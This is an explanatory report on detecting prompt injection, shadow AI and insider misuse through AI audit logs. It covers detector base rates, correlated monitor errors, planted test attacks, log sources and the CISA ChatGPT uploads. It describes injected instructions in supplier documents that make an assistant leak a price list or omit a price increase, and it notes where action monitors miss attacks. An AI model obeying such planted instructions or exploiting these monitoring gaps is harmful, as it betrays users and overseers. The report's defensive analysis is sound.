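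In the Orrin case, an XPIADetected flag on the supplier's document might start the investigation. To establish the scope, the analyst would note the buyer, the time and the chat window, and check whether anyone else had used Copilot on the same file. The context would show that Copilot also accessed the price list, which the request to summarise Orrin's terms doesn't obviously explain. That makes the flag much more suspicious than it would be by itself. If the same flag appeared when a member of the security team opened an article about prompt injection, and Copilot had accessed no other file, the analyst could probably close the case in a few minutes.

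Most of this work needs only metadata. Microsoft treats a true value for JailbreakDetected as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack, according to TechInformed's report on the playbook. The playbook also recommends checking when one user generates more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but notes that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that many.

### Why most alerts are false

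Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant handles 100,000 interactions a day, including those that other programs start, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag 9 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the other 99,990 interactions. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts will be attacks, so the precision is about 0.9%.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of events that are real incidents, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. Out of *N* events, the detector raises *N* × *b* × *D* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F* false ones. Precision is the true alerts divided by all the alerts, and *N* cancels out:

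precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

In the example, *b* is 0.0001, so the false positive rate has 9,999 times as much weight as the detection rate. The table shows what happens when the firm improves either rate.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
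| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Catching every attack barely changes the precision. Cutting the false positive rate to one in 10,000 raises it to nearly half.

People tend to judge a positive result without considering how common the condition is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to a small computer installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both, two-thirds of its alerts would be real at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at a rate of one in 1,000.

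Axelsson estimated the traffic figures for an imaginary site. The paper also suggests that operators lose trust in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but the evidence comes from studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment with security staff.

Tarnbrook's 1,000 false alerts a day would be a heavy load. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation gets roughly 100 security alerts a day from all its systems, and the largest close to 1,000, though it warns that reported volumes vary widely. If each of Tarnbrook's false alerts took ten minutes to dismiss, it would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to clear them.

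According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts working under time pressure typically recognise 85% to 90% of real incidents and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alerts. At those rates, Tarnbrook's reviewers would send about 8 real attacks and 200 to 300 false alerts to the next stage in a day. The language-model agent in the same test recognised 97% of real incidents but dismissed only 73% of false alerts, so it would send on a similar number of alerts.

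### What a quoted rate leaves out

A precision figure is only as reliable as the base rate it assumes, which is an estimate at best. Tarnbrook's original detector would have a precision of 8.3% if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack, and 47.6% if one in 100 were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the same two base rates for defences against impersonation, recommends stating the assumed base rate and reporting precision over a plausible range of rates.

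Vendors often test detectors on sets where attacks are common, which makes precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) higher than it would be where attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated this effect in *PIDS-Bench* for a prompt-injection detector they had trained. Its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. At Tarnbrook's rate of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

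A buyer also has to ask whether a detector's false positive rate is per window or per document, because many detectors read a long document as a series of short windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the false positive rate for a document as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of windows and *p* is the rate for each window. A 2,000-word document with 402 windows and a rate of 1% per window would have a 98% chance of a false alarm, if the errors in different windows were independent. Tarnbrook's supplier contracts are often longer than 2,000 words.

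Checking fewer interactions can reduce false alerts. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 interactions send anything outside the firm, and all ten attacks are among them. Running the original detector on those 1,000 would produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, a precision of roughly 48%. But it would miss attacks that send nothing outside the firm, such as an instruction to leave a price increase out of a summary.

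### Asking for a second signal

Tarnbrook could also keep its original detector and raise an alert only when a second signal also fires. Suppose the second signal fires on 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Both will fire on 90% × 80% = 72% of attacks, or about 7 a day, and on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of harmless interactions, or about 10 a day. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 42%, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 72%.

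Uber's system makes a similar trade-off, since the stronger model examines only the sessions that the cheap model flags as suspicious. When Li and colleagues removed the first stage, the system caught about 80% of test attacks, up from 67%. It also raised two false alarms, up from none, and the cost per task rose by 29%.

A firm should not require a second event for every alert. Microsoft's playbook matches an Azure AI credential-theft alert with an action such as listing secret keys when the two occur within an hour of each other. According to TechInformed, exposed credentials need fixing even if no second event turns up.

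Risk-based alerting combines signals more loosely. Weak alerts add to a running score for a person or a computer, and analysts look at the highest scores. By default, the Splunk rule adds 20 points to the user's score without sending an alert to an analyst. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a version that ranks alerts. On average, it gave the most weight to how many different rules fired on the same machine within about an hour. In one dataset of 9,186 alerts, 44 were true. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been sorted by severity.

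An analyst would still have had to read about 919 alerts to find those 43, a precision of about 5%. None of the alerts came from AI audit logs, and seven of the eight datasets used simulated staff. Attackers can also lower their scores by spacing out their steps, although the tests suggest that one step often triggers several rules, which makes this harder.

### Why two signals often make the same mistakes

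The 42% figure depends on the second signal firing on only 1% of the first detector's false alarms, but whatever causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in the other. A Tarnbrook security officer preparing a talk on prompt injection would paste in attack phrases that set off both a keyword rule and a classifier. At the end of a quarter, purchasing staff open more files and send more emails to suppliers, so both counts would rise above their baselines together for an innocent reason.

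If the second signal fired on 10% of the first detector's false alarms, Tarnbrook would get about 100 false alerts a day and a precision of 6.7%. At 50%, it would get 500 and a precision of 1.4%. But if both signals tended to catch the same real attacks, the combined detection rate would rise from 72% towards 80%, the second signal's own rate.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often several checks on an agent's proposed actions miss the same harmful ones. Any one check can stop an action before it runs, so a harmful action gets through only if every check misses it. Two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 harmful actions. They missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the models missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

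Missed attacks overlapped almost as much between models from different companies as between models from one company, so buying a second model from another vendor may add less protection than expected. Yang could not tell whether the models share a flaw or some actions are hard for any model to judge. The study found no sign of a link between the errors of rules and those of models, but its sample was too small to rule one out. It also measured only missed attacks, whereas a firm that requires two signals to agree needs to know how often their false alarms overlap. Tarnbrook can measure this from its own alerts by counting how often the second signal fires when the first has turned out to be wrong.

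Pairing a rule with a model that reads a different part of the log therefore works better than pairing two models that read the same prompt. But the rules have to suit the systems they monitor. Yang's rules missed about 6% of harmful actions on the two test sets that their developers had used to improve them, and 52.9% on a set covering cloud systems that the rules were not written for.

### Measuring a detector with planted attacks

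To estimate a detection rate, a security team needs known attacks, so it usually plants them. Tarnbrook's team could write 50 documents with hidden instructions, have a test account ask the assistant to summarise each one, and count how many runs the detector flags. It would also need to test harmless documents to count false alarms. Any emails that the hidden instructions tell the assistant to send should go to an address the team controls.

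A test like this covers the whole route from the assistant to the analyst's screen, so a missed attack may also reveal an export that stopped working. The team should mark the planted runs so nobody mistakes them for real incidents. At Uber, 17% of the alerts that analysts reviewed were accurate but harmless, and the company's own security testers had caused most of them.

To label test data correctly, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, repeated the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks without running a model, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled any result that changed as injected. Across 15 prompt-injection detectors at their default settings, the false positive rate on the harmless results ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector rated the message "Password updated." as certain to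 be an attack.

Detectors that did well on one set of planted attacks often did not do well on another. One detector, with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, caught 95% of the attacks in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2% in a benchmark of agent tasks. Its training data had included material from the first benchmark. All of Liu's attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get past it more often.

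Small tests also leave wide margins of error. Uber's detector caught 28 of 42 planted attacks, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%, even for attacks of the same kind. It raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a 7% chance of also raising none. In daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts false and 34% to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. The developers say the test set does not reflect how often each kind of incident occurs at the company.

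The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure in daily use, because nearly all traffic is harmless and analysts see every false alert. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the attacks the detector missed. If Tarnbrook's team confirms 9 attacks in a month, the detector may have caught 9 out of 10 or 9 out of 60. Planting test attacks doesn't reliably show the detection rate for real ones, because the planted attacks resemble those the team thought of, and real attackers may be doing something else.

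Reading a random sample of unflagged records is likely to find missed incidents only when they are common. On the day in the example, the one missed attack is among about 99,000 unflagged interactions, so an analyst who read 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The firm is more likely to learn of that attack from outside, perhaps when a customer mentions seeing Tarnbrook's price list.

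## How can logs reveal AI tools that nobody approved?

When a Tarnbrook engineer pastes a customer's specifications into a free chatbot, the firm's own assistant records nothing. But the laptop has to look up the chatbot's address, connect to it and send the text, and each step can leave an entry in another log. To find shadow AI, a security team collects these entries, compares them with a list of AI services and removes any use the firm has approved.

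### Where unapproved tools leave traces

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into a computer's numeric address. A log of these lookups shows which device looked up which name, and when. It covers the browser and most other programs on the device, but it does not show whether anyone typed anything. It also undercounts use, because a device stores each answer and does not look up the name again until that answer expires. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that answers for OpenAI's service expired within 60 seconds, and those for three other AI providers within 300. Someone who keeps a single connection open all afternoon may produce only one lookup.

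A web proxy is a server through which a firm routes its staff's web traffic. Its log can record the person's name and how much data went each way. The amount sent is useful because pasting a contract into an AI tool sends out more data than reading a web page. TechTarget's *5 clues your network has shadow AI* recommends looking for outgoing requests that are larger than those from ordinary browsing.

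Data loss prevention (DLP) software in the browser inspects text before the browser encrypts it, so it can record that someone pasted customer data and into which site. Microsoft's audit records of outside AI apps come partly from this kind of software. The software usually covers only browsers that the firm manages.

Software inventories list the programs installed on each laptop, such as a chatbot's desktop app or Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer. They do not show whether anyone uses these programs, and they omit short scripts, which need no installation. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool for Windows, fills part of this gap by recording each program that starts, the connections it makes and, if the firm turns the option on, its domain lookups.

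Identity logs record the permissions that staff give to outside apps. Under a standard called OAuth, an employee can click "allow" and give a note-taking app access to a work mailbox without revealing a password. The app's servers can then read the mail directly from the mail provider. None of that traffic passes through the laptop or the office network, so the log entry for the original click may be the only trace. TechTarget suggests searching for unverified apps that request more access than they need, such as permission to read and write mail. Such connections seem to be common. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports a November 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK and US, run by Sapio Research for the security company BlackFog, in which 51% admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval.

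A cloud provider's activity log lists which account called which service. If the account that runs Tarnbrook's website starts calling a language model and nobody has approved an AI feature for the site, the firm has found an unapproved project in its own cloud. Developers may also call a model with a key they obtained privately. TechTarget advises checking outgoing traffic for keys that match no approved company account, though a proxy can read the keys only if it decrypts the traffic.

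ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends searching expense claims for AI subscriptions that have no budget. Claims can reveal a tool that someone uses only on a home computer, which no network log would show, but they cannot reveal free tools.

### From traces to a list of names

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the AI services, with every web address that each one uses. Published catalogues are a good start. The one that Canale and Soulis built has 184 entries, including companies that resell access to other companies' models.
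2. Match a month of traffic to the list, and record each use as a combination of person, service and account.
3. Remove the approved combinations.
4. Separate work accounts from personal accounts in what remains.
5. Rank the remaining combinations by the amount of data sent.
6. Ask the person behind each one, starting at the top, what they use the tool for and why.

Identifying the account is the hard part. Browser DLP software or a decrypting proxy may show which address the person signed in with. Without either, the team can compare ordinary proxy logs with the approved assistant's audit log. If the proxy shows a buyer sending data to the assistant's website at 14:03, and the assistant's log has no entry for that buyer around then, the buyer was probably signed in to a personal account. The team should ignore very small transfers, because web pages often contact their servers in the background.

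Suppose Tarnbrook runs this search, and the vendor of its approved assistant also offers free personal accounts on the same website. The search finds 1,230 people who sent data to a listed service, in 1,610 combinations:

| Combination | Number | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved assistant, work account | 1,150 | Yes |
| Approved assistant, personal account | 140 | No |
| Other AI service, personal account | 260 | No |
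| Other AI service, account registered with a work email address | 40 | No |
| Other AI service, program with its own key | 20 | No |

Removing the approved combinations leaves 460, which belong to 390 people, of whom 310 also use the approved assistant properly. The team would have found only the other 80 people if it had removed every approved user from the search, and would have missed the 140 personal accounts on the assistant's website if it had removed that site instead. It therefore has to remove only approved combinations of person, service and account.

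The ranking might include these four entries:

| Person and tool | Sent in the month | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Service engineer, script calling an outside model | 2,100 MB | It summarises pump sensor readings every ten minutes |
| Sales manager, free chatbot, personal account | 310 MB | Rewrites customer presentations |
| Marketing officer, image generator, work email address | 60 MB | Edits product photographs from the public website |
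| Buyer, free translation service, personal account | 2 MB | Translates supplier emails, including confidential prices |

The buyer sent the least data but may have caused more harm than the marketing officer. Text takes up little space, so a list of 5,000 customers at 100 characters each is only half a megabyte. Ranking people by volume is a reasonable way to decide whom to ask first, but the team should also move people up the ranking if they handle sensitive files, and question a few of those at the bottom.

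Some matches will be false. Eight entries in Canale and Soulis's catalogue belong to sites that also carry ordinary traffic, such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. Traffic at regular intervals, like that from the engineer's script, suggests a program, but TechTarget notes that backups and monitoring systems produce the same pattern.

### Finding home-made agents

The engineer's script is harder to find than a chatbot because it runs inside Python, which many engineers use for other work. One approach is to look for behaviour typical of an agent, such as keeping a connection open to a remote service while running commands on the laptop. Canale and Soulis point out that software installers and code editors do this too. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically except for which service they contact. A detector based only on behaviour has to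 flag both or neither.

Agent Detector reports a program as a probable AI agent if it contacts a known AI service and starts a command shell, the part of the operating system that runs typed commands. Its developers tested it on one Windows laptop with 12 imitation agents and nine harmless tasks, three of which behaved like the agents. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless tasks, while two rules based only on behaviour each flagged four of them.

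The paper acknowledges that these results overstate how well the tool works. The researchers had corrected it after it failed some of the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, but in normal use the tool scans once an hour. In 40 scans at random moments, it detected an intermittently connected agent 15 times. It also missed a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside a Linux system running within Windows, and an agent that reached its model through an unlisted address. Continuous logging with Sysmon would probably catch the five-second script, if the firm can afford to collect and store that many records.

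### What these searches miss

A personal phone may leave domain lookups in the logs if it uses the office guest Wi-Fi instead of a mobile network, but these identify the device, not its owner. Office network logs can also miss work laptops used at home, unless the firm installs its proxy software on them.

Personal accounts on an approved website are easy to overlook because the address in the log is one the firm expects. They are probably common. In the BlackFog survey, 34% of respondents admitted using free versions of tools that their company had approved. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI is becoming enterprise security's biggest blind spot* reports that 47% of companies' generative AI use goes through personal accounts, but it does not name the research behind that figure.

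AI features inside approved software are even harder to detect. When the vendor of Tarnbrook's customer database adds an AI summary button in an update, the traffic goes to the same address as before. Rowe cites a warning from the security vendor Zscaler that such features are often on by default and escape older filters. SC Media's *The rise of shadow AIT* mentions browser extensions such as Grammarly, which many people do not think of as AI. A team is more likely to find these features by reading release notes and checking administrator settings than by searching traffic.

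A model that runs on the laptop exchanges no data with an outside AI service, so data leaks are less of a worry. The user has to get the model first, usually by downloading several gigabytes from a site such as Ollama's model library, and that download would appear in the proxy log.

A proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot read encrypted prompts, but it can still record the site's name and the amount of data. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name too, though the firm's log of domain lookups may still contain it unless the program also encrypts its lookups. Researchers have identified individual agents from the size and timing of encrypted messages, but Canale and Soulis note that such methods need specially trained models and do not identify the user. A firm can decrypt traffic at its proxy, but this exposes private browsing, such as staff members' banking and medical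 appointments.

New services are missing from any list until someone adds them. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps matches network traffic against a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that the tool "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog". Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of their catalogue lacked some of the addresses that Anthropic publishes for its service. A partial remedy is to search for unlisted sites that several people have recently begun sending large amounts of data to, and have an analyst check each one.

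### How common is shadow AI, and how much of it do firms see?

Canale and Soulis also cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies. Some of them may have broken the rules with an approved tool, so the figure is not a count of shadow AI. In the same study, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, but some may have hidden it only from a colleague or client.

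Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports a survey by the company TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees, but gives no sample size. If the pattern holds at Tarnbrook, a search that exempted senior managers would miss the group most likely to use unapproved AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an academic paper on critical infrastructure, reports that Australian studies also found widespread shadow AI, including routine sharing of sensitive data with public tools.

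In a survey commissioned by the security company Bitdefender, 47.4% of more than 1,200 IT and security professionals said they had only partial or no visibility into shadow AI tools or personal accounts that staff used for work. Most of that group could monitor approved AI tools but not the rest, according to Bitdefender's *Rapidly Rising Risk*. The respondents worked at organisations with 500 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the UK and the US. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they answered between April and June 2026.

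The other 51.8% reported full visibility, which is hard to believe given the blind spots above. Respondents were judging their own monitoring, and Bitdefender found that 57.8% of managers believed they had full visibility, compared with 45.9% of practitioners, who are presumably closer to the logs. Bitdefender sells security software, so it benefits if firms worry about what they can't see.

### The $670,000 figure

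Articles on shadow AI often state that it adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. TechRadar's opinion piece credits the figure to research by the company Netwrix, but it comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, and IBM sponsored and analysed the work. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none.

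This is a correlation. IBM examined each of 30 factors in isolation, so the study can't show whether shadow AI caused the extra cost or whether something that tends to accompany it did. A firm with too few security staff, for example, may have more shadow AI and also take longer to contain a breach. In the same report, breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organisations with a severe shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at the others. Some of the $670,000 could reflect that shortage.

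The report lists other limits. The sample was not statistical, so margins of error do not apply, and IBM believes it overrepresented organisations with more mature security. Respondents estimated many of the costs. The study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

IBM published a newer edition in July 2026, covering 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% the year before, and that the breaches involved cost an average of $5.39 million. That is $400,000 above the global average of $4.99 million. The closest 2025 equivalent is a gap of about $200,000 between breaches involving shadow AI and that year's average. The $670,000 reported in 2025 is not comparable because it was the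 difference between organisations with high and low levels of shadow AI. The rise from 20% to 43% also calls for some caution, because each edition studies a different set of organisations.

For a firm deciding whether to search its logs, it may be more useful to know how few others do. In the 2025 study, 37% of breached organisations had a policy for managing AI, and 34% of those regularly audited for unapproved AI, so only about one in eight reported both.

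### Do bans push AI use out of view?

Many security advisers argue that banning AI tools makes shadow AI harder to manage, because staff who still want the tools switch to phones and personal accounts, where the firm has no logs. Chase Cunningham, who advises several security companies, says in TechTarget's *Employees' shadow AI use is poorly monitored, survey finds* that simply forbidding generative AI "frequently pushes usage further underground". A Sumo Logic executive makes a similar argument in the SC Media article, which describes a webcast that the company sponsored. Sumo Logic sells log-analysis software, so it has a commercial interest in firms monitoring AI instead of blocking it.

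These claims are stated more confidently than the evidence supports, since most of it is what people say they would do. TechRadar cites a finding by the software company Software AG that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third said they would continue even if they risked disciplinary action. These answers suggest that a ban would not end shadow AI, but they are not evidence that it would hide more of it. A ban could also reduce use. If 46% of Tarnbrook's 390 people carried on, about 180 would still use unapproved tools and 210 would stop. The firm would have less shadow AI but might detect a smaller share of what was left.

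Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as the baseline measures. The result depends on numbers the modellers chose, so it supports the claim more than it tests it. TechRadar also mentions, without giving a source, a healthcare organisation where unauthorised use fell by 89% after it replaced a ban with approved tools. Some fall was inevitable, because approving a tool makes its existing users authorised even if nobody changes their behaviour.

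The first reason to restrict AI tools is that a firm can't take back what its staff have already sent. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it discovered that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. European data protection law also requires a firm to know which outside companies process personal data on its behalf, and it can't know this if employees can choose any service. Blocking a tool also shows employees that it isn't approved. About 14% of employees in TrustedTech's survey said they used AI tools without knowing whether their employer had approved them.

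Blocking an AI tool still leaves some visibility, because a proxy usually records the attempts it blocks. If 50 people at Tarnbrook try to reach a blocked chatbot in one week and none of them tries again, the firm knows whom to ask. It can't tell from the proxy log whether they gave up or used the chatbot on their phones. A useful clue is whether they started using the approved assistant instead.

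For most firms the sensible choice is probably somewhere in between. Tarnbrook could block the services with the worst terms, use DLP software to keep confidential files from reaching the others, and offer an approved tool that does the job well. The BlackFog survey gives some support for offering an approved tool, since 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. But 60% said unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines, so a slow or limited official tool would probably not be enough.

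When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice with the firm's policy and a contact address, and the user has to acknowledge it. The notice returns every hour while the agent remains. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use these tools mean no harm and mainly need to learn that a policy exists. They have not yet tested whether the notice changes what people do.

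Monitoring can push people away from approved tools. Help Net Security suggests that some of the decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey may avoid approved platforms because they do not want their activity tracked. Canale and Soulis warn that even an hourly record of which tools are running, without prompts, builds up into a timeline of when each person works with an agent. In France, an employer must tell staff about such a system before using it, and a firm with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council. Tarnbrook can reduce the intrusion by collecting the names of tools and the amounts of data sent, but not the text of prompts, and by deleting the records once it has spoken to the people concerned.

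## How can logs reveal misuse by people who have permission to use the system?

A sales manager who uses Tarnbrook's approved assistant to gather customer contracts for a future employer will not appear in a search for unapproved tools. The manager also has permission to open every file involved. The evidence is in the assistant's log, but the firm can interpret it only by comparing it with the manager's past use, colleagues' use, and what happened to the files afterwards.

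### Four situations and the fields that separate them

| Situation | Example at Tarnbrook | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless disclosure | A personnel officer has the assistant tidy up a colleague's medical notes and saves the result in a folder the whole firm can read | Sensitivity label on the source file, text of the prompt, folder and permissions of the saved file |
| Deliberate collection | A sales manager gathers the terms of every customer contract a week before resigning | Number of different files opened, exported responses, later downloads |
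| Forbidden use | A team leader asks the assistant to rank the team for redundancy, which the firm's rules prohibit | Text of the prompt and response |
| Stolen account | An outsider signs in with a buyer's password and asks where the firm keeps its suppliers' bank details | Network address, device, browser and time of the sign-in |

Labels help most with careless disclosure, but only if the assistant opened a labelled file. If the personnel officer pasted the notes into the prompt, the record has no file entry or label, so only the prompt text or DLP software could reveal the disclosure.

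Deliberate data collection usually shows up in metadata, but it looks different when someone uses an AI assistant. Someone who wanted the discounts in 300 contracts used to have to open 300 documents. Now a single request for "the discount and renewal date in each customer contract" may open dozens of files and put everything worth stealing in a one-page answer. Analysts should therefore count files instead of requests, and treat an exported response as seriously as a downloaded file. The log's list of files is sometimes incomplete, so the count may be too low.

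Forbidden use is often invisible in metadata. A team leader who opens six staff appraisals through the assistant might be preparing for annual reviews.

If someone steals the buyer's account, every entry in the assistant's log still carries the buyer's name. Copilot's audit details don't include the device, so an analyst has to match the times of the prompts with the sign-in log. A sign-in from a country where the buyer has never worked, minutes before the first prompt, would be a strong sign of theft. So would a newly registered phone for login codes, or questions the buyer could already answer. The analyst should then telephone the buyer rather than email, because an intruder may be reading the buyer's email. A sign-in from the buyer's usual laptop in the office makes password theft unlikely, but a colleague could still have used the laptop while it was unlocked.

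### Comparing a person with colleagues

Suppose nine people in Tarnbrook's contracts team opened these numbers of confidential files through the assistant in one week: 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 41.

The usual test, which flags anyone more than three standard deviations above the average, misses the last person. The average is 10.7 and the standard deviation is 10.9, so 41 is only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Both figures include the 41, which raises them. In a group of nine, nobody can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above the average, however many files they open.

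A robust score avoids this by using medians, which one extreme value barely affects:

score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The median, or middle value, is 7.
2. The distances from 7 are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 34.
3. In order, these are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 34. The middle one is 2, so the MAD is 2.
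4. The last person's score is 0.6745 × 34 / 2, or about 11.5.

The factor 0.6745 scales the score so that, when data follow a bell curve, it is roughly the number of standard deviations from the average. A common threshold is 3.5, which for this team means 18 files or more. If the last person had opened 400 files, the median and the MAD would have stayed the same.

The person with 10 files scores 0.6745 × 3 / 2, or about 1, which wouldn't attract attention. But someone who normally needs seven files and takes three extra every week will have collected 78 extra files after six months. A longer window may help. If the team's median over 26 weeks is 182 files and the MAD is 14, someone who opened 260 would score about 3.8 and cross the threshold. The longer window doesn't help if some people always handle more contracts than others, because the MAD then grows as fast as the median. A 26-week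 window also needs 182 days of records, two more than Copilot keeps by default.

The formula doesn't work when more than half the group has the same count. If six of nine people opened no confidential files, the median and the MAD are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. This will happen often with rarely used files. A firm can set a minimum MAD of, say, 1, or list everyone who opened such a file.

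Comparing people's activity with their own past catches different cases than comparing it with their colleagues' activity. Someone who starts collecting files in their first week has no earlier pattern to depart from, so only comparison with colleagues would reveal them. But each week, that comparison would also wrongly flag someone whose job has always involved 40 files a week.

### What changes the reading of a high score

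A score of 11.5 means the person's use was unusual for that team, but it doesn't show that anything was wrong. If the person handles all the annual renewals, last year's renewals would be a better comparison than the team.

The number of files a user opens should be read alongside their sensitivity labels. Opening four files labeled for the board may be more worrying than opening 41 with a label that the whole sales department sees every day. An analyst could weight the count by label, although the weights would be guesses and some sensitive files have no label.

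Leaving dates come from the personnel system, and the firm usually learns them late. The sales manager gathered the contracts a week before resigning, when there was no leaving date to check. When someone gives notice, the firm should therefore search the records from the preceding weeks, which it can do only if it has kept them.

Later downloads are the strongest of these signals because they show files or answers leaving the assistant. The analyst would look for exported responses, copies to a USB stick, and email to a personal address in the following days. Finding none would prove little, since the manager could have photographed the screen.

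A rough calculation shows how a few such facts can together make theft likely. Suppose 1 in 50 people who score above the threshold is stealing data, and half of the thieves have just resigned, compared with 2% of the innocent. Resignation is then 25 times as common among thieves, so it raises the chance of theft from 2% to about 34%. If 40% of thieves also copy files to a USB stick, compared with 5% of innocent people, seeing someone do so raises the chance to about 80%.

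The last step probably overstates the chance of misuse, because innocent people who are leaving often copy personal files or prepare a handover. If 20% of them copy something to a USB stick, the chance is only about 51%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

### The uploads at the US cyber agency

In January 2026 Politico reported that automated security alerts had flagged uploads to ChatGPT by Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (summarised in The Independent, *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*). Unnamed officials said that he had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". Senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, held a review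 in August, but its outcome remained unknown.

CISA said that its acting director, Gottumukkala, had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The department blocked the tool for most staff at the time. Permission to use a tool doesn't determine which documents may go into it, so a log search has to check the two separately. If the reports are right, CISA's sensors did this, because they kept raising alerts about him despite his exemption from the block. A firm that exempts someone from a block can easily exempt them from its content checks by mistake.

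The two accounts also disagree about dates. Hansen, in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under ‘Short-Term’ Exception*, notes that the agency put the last use in mid-July, while Politico described warnings as late as the first week of August. One official counted several warnings in that week alone, according to Eastern Eye's *US cyber chief uploaded sensitive government files to ChatGPT despite security warnings*. One of the accounts may be wrong, or the alerts may be dated by when software processed the uploads. A record of when each upload and each alert occurred would settle the matter.

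An alert also doesn't provide all the information needed to answer later questions. According to Eastern Eye, the department's policy requires security officials to investigate any exposure of official-use documents and consider discipline. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for copies of every uploaded document and the full findings of the review, and asking whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. An organisation could answer the first request with confidence only if it had kept copies of the documents.

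Later that month the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) lists the uploads among several concerns about Gottumukkala's leadership but does not report that they caused the move. A senior official praised Gottumukkala's work. The case also raises the question of who reviews an alert about the person in charge. At Tarnbrook, an alert about the chief executive should go to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, such as a board member.

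### Can a language model find the insider?

Peer comparison looks at one number at a time, whereas an investigator combines many kinds of evidence. Song, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to automate that work in *Audit-LLM* with several agents, all running on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

A "Decomposer" agent looks at samples of each type of log entry and divides the investigation into smaller tasks, such as checking whether someone visited a suspicious website. A "Tool Builder" agent writes a short program for each task, such as one that calculates how often a person normally logs in. These programs search the full logs, so the model doesn't have to read millions of entries. Two "Executor" agents then run the programs independently, and each gives a verdict with reasons. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and reconsiders, for a limited number of rounds.

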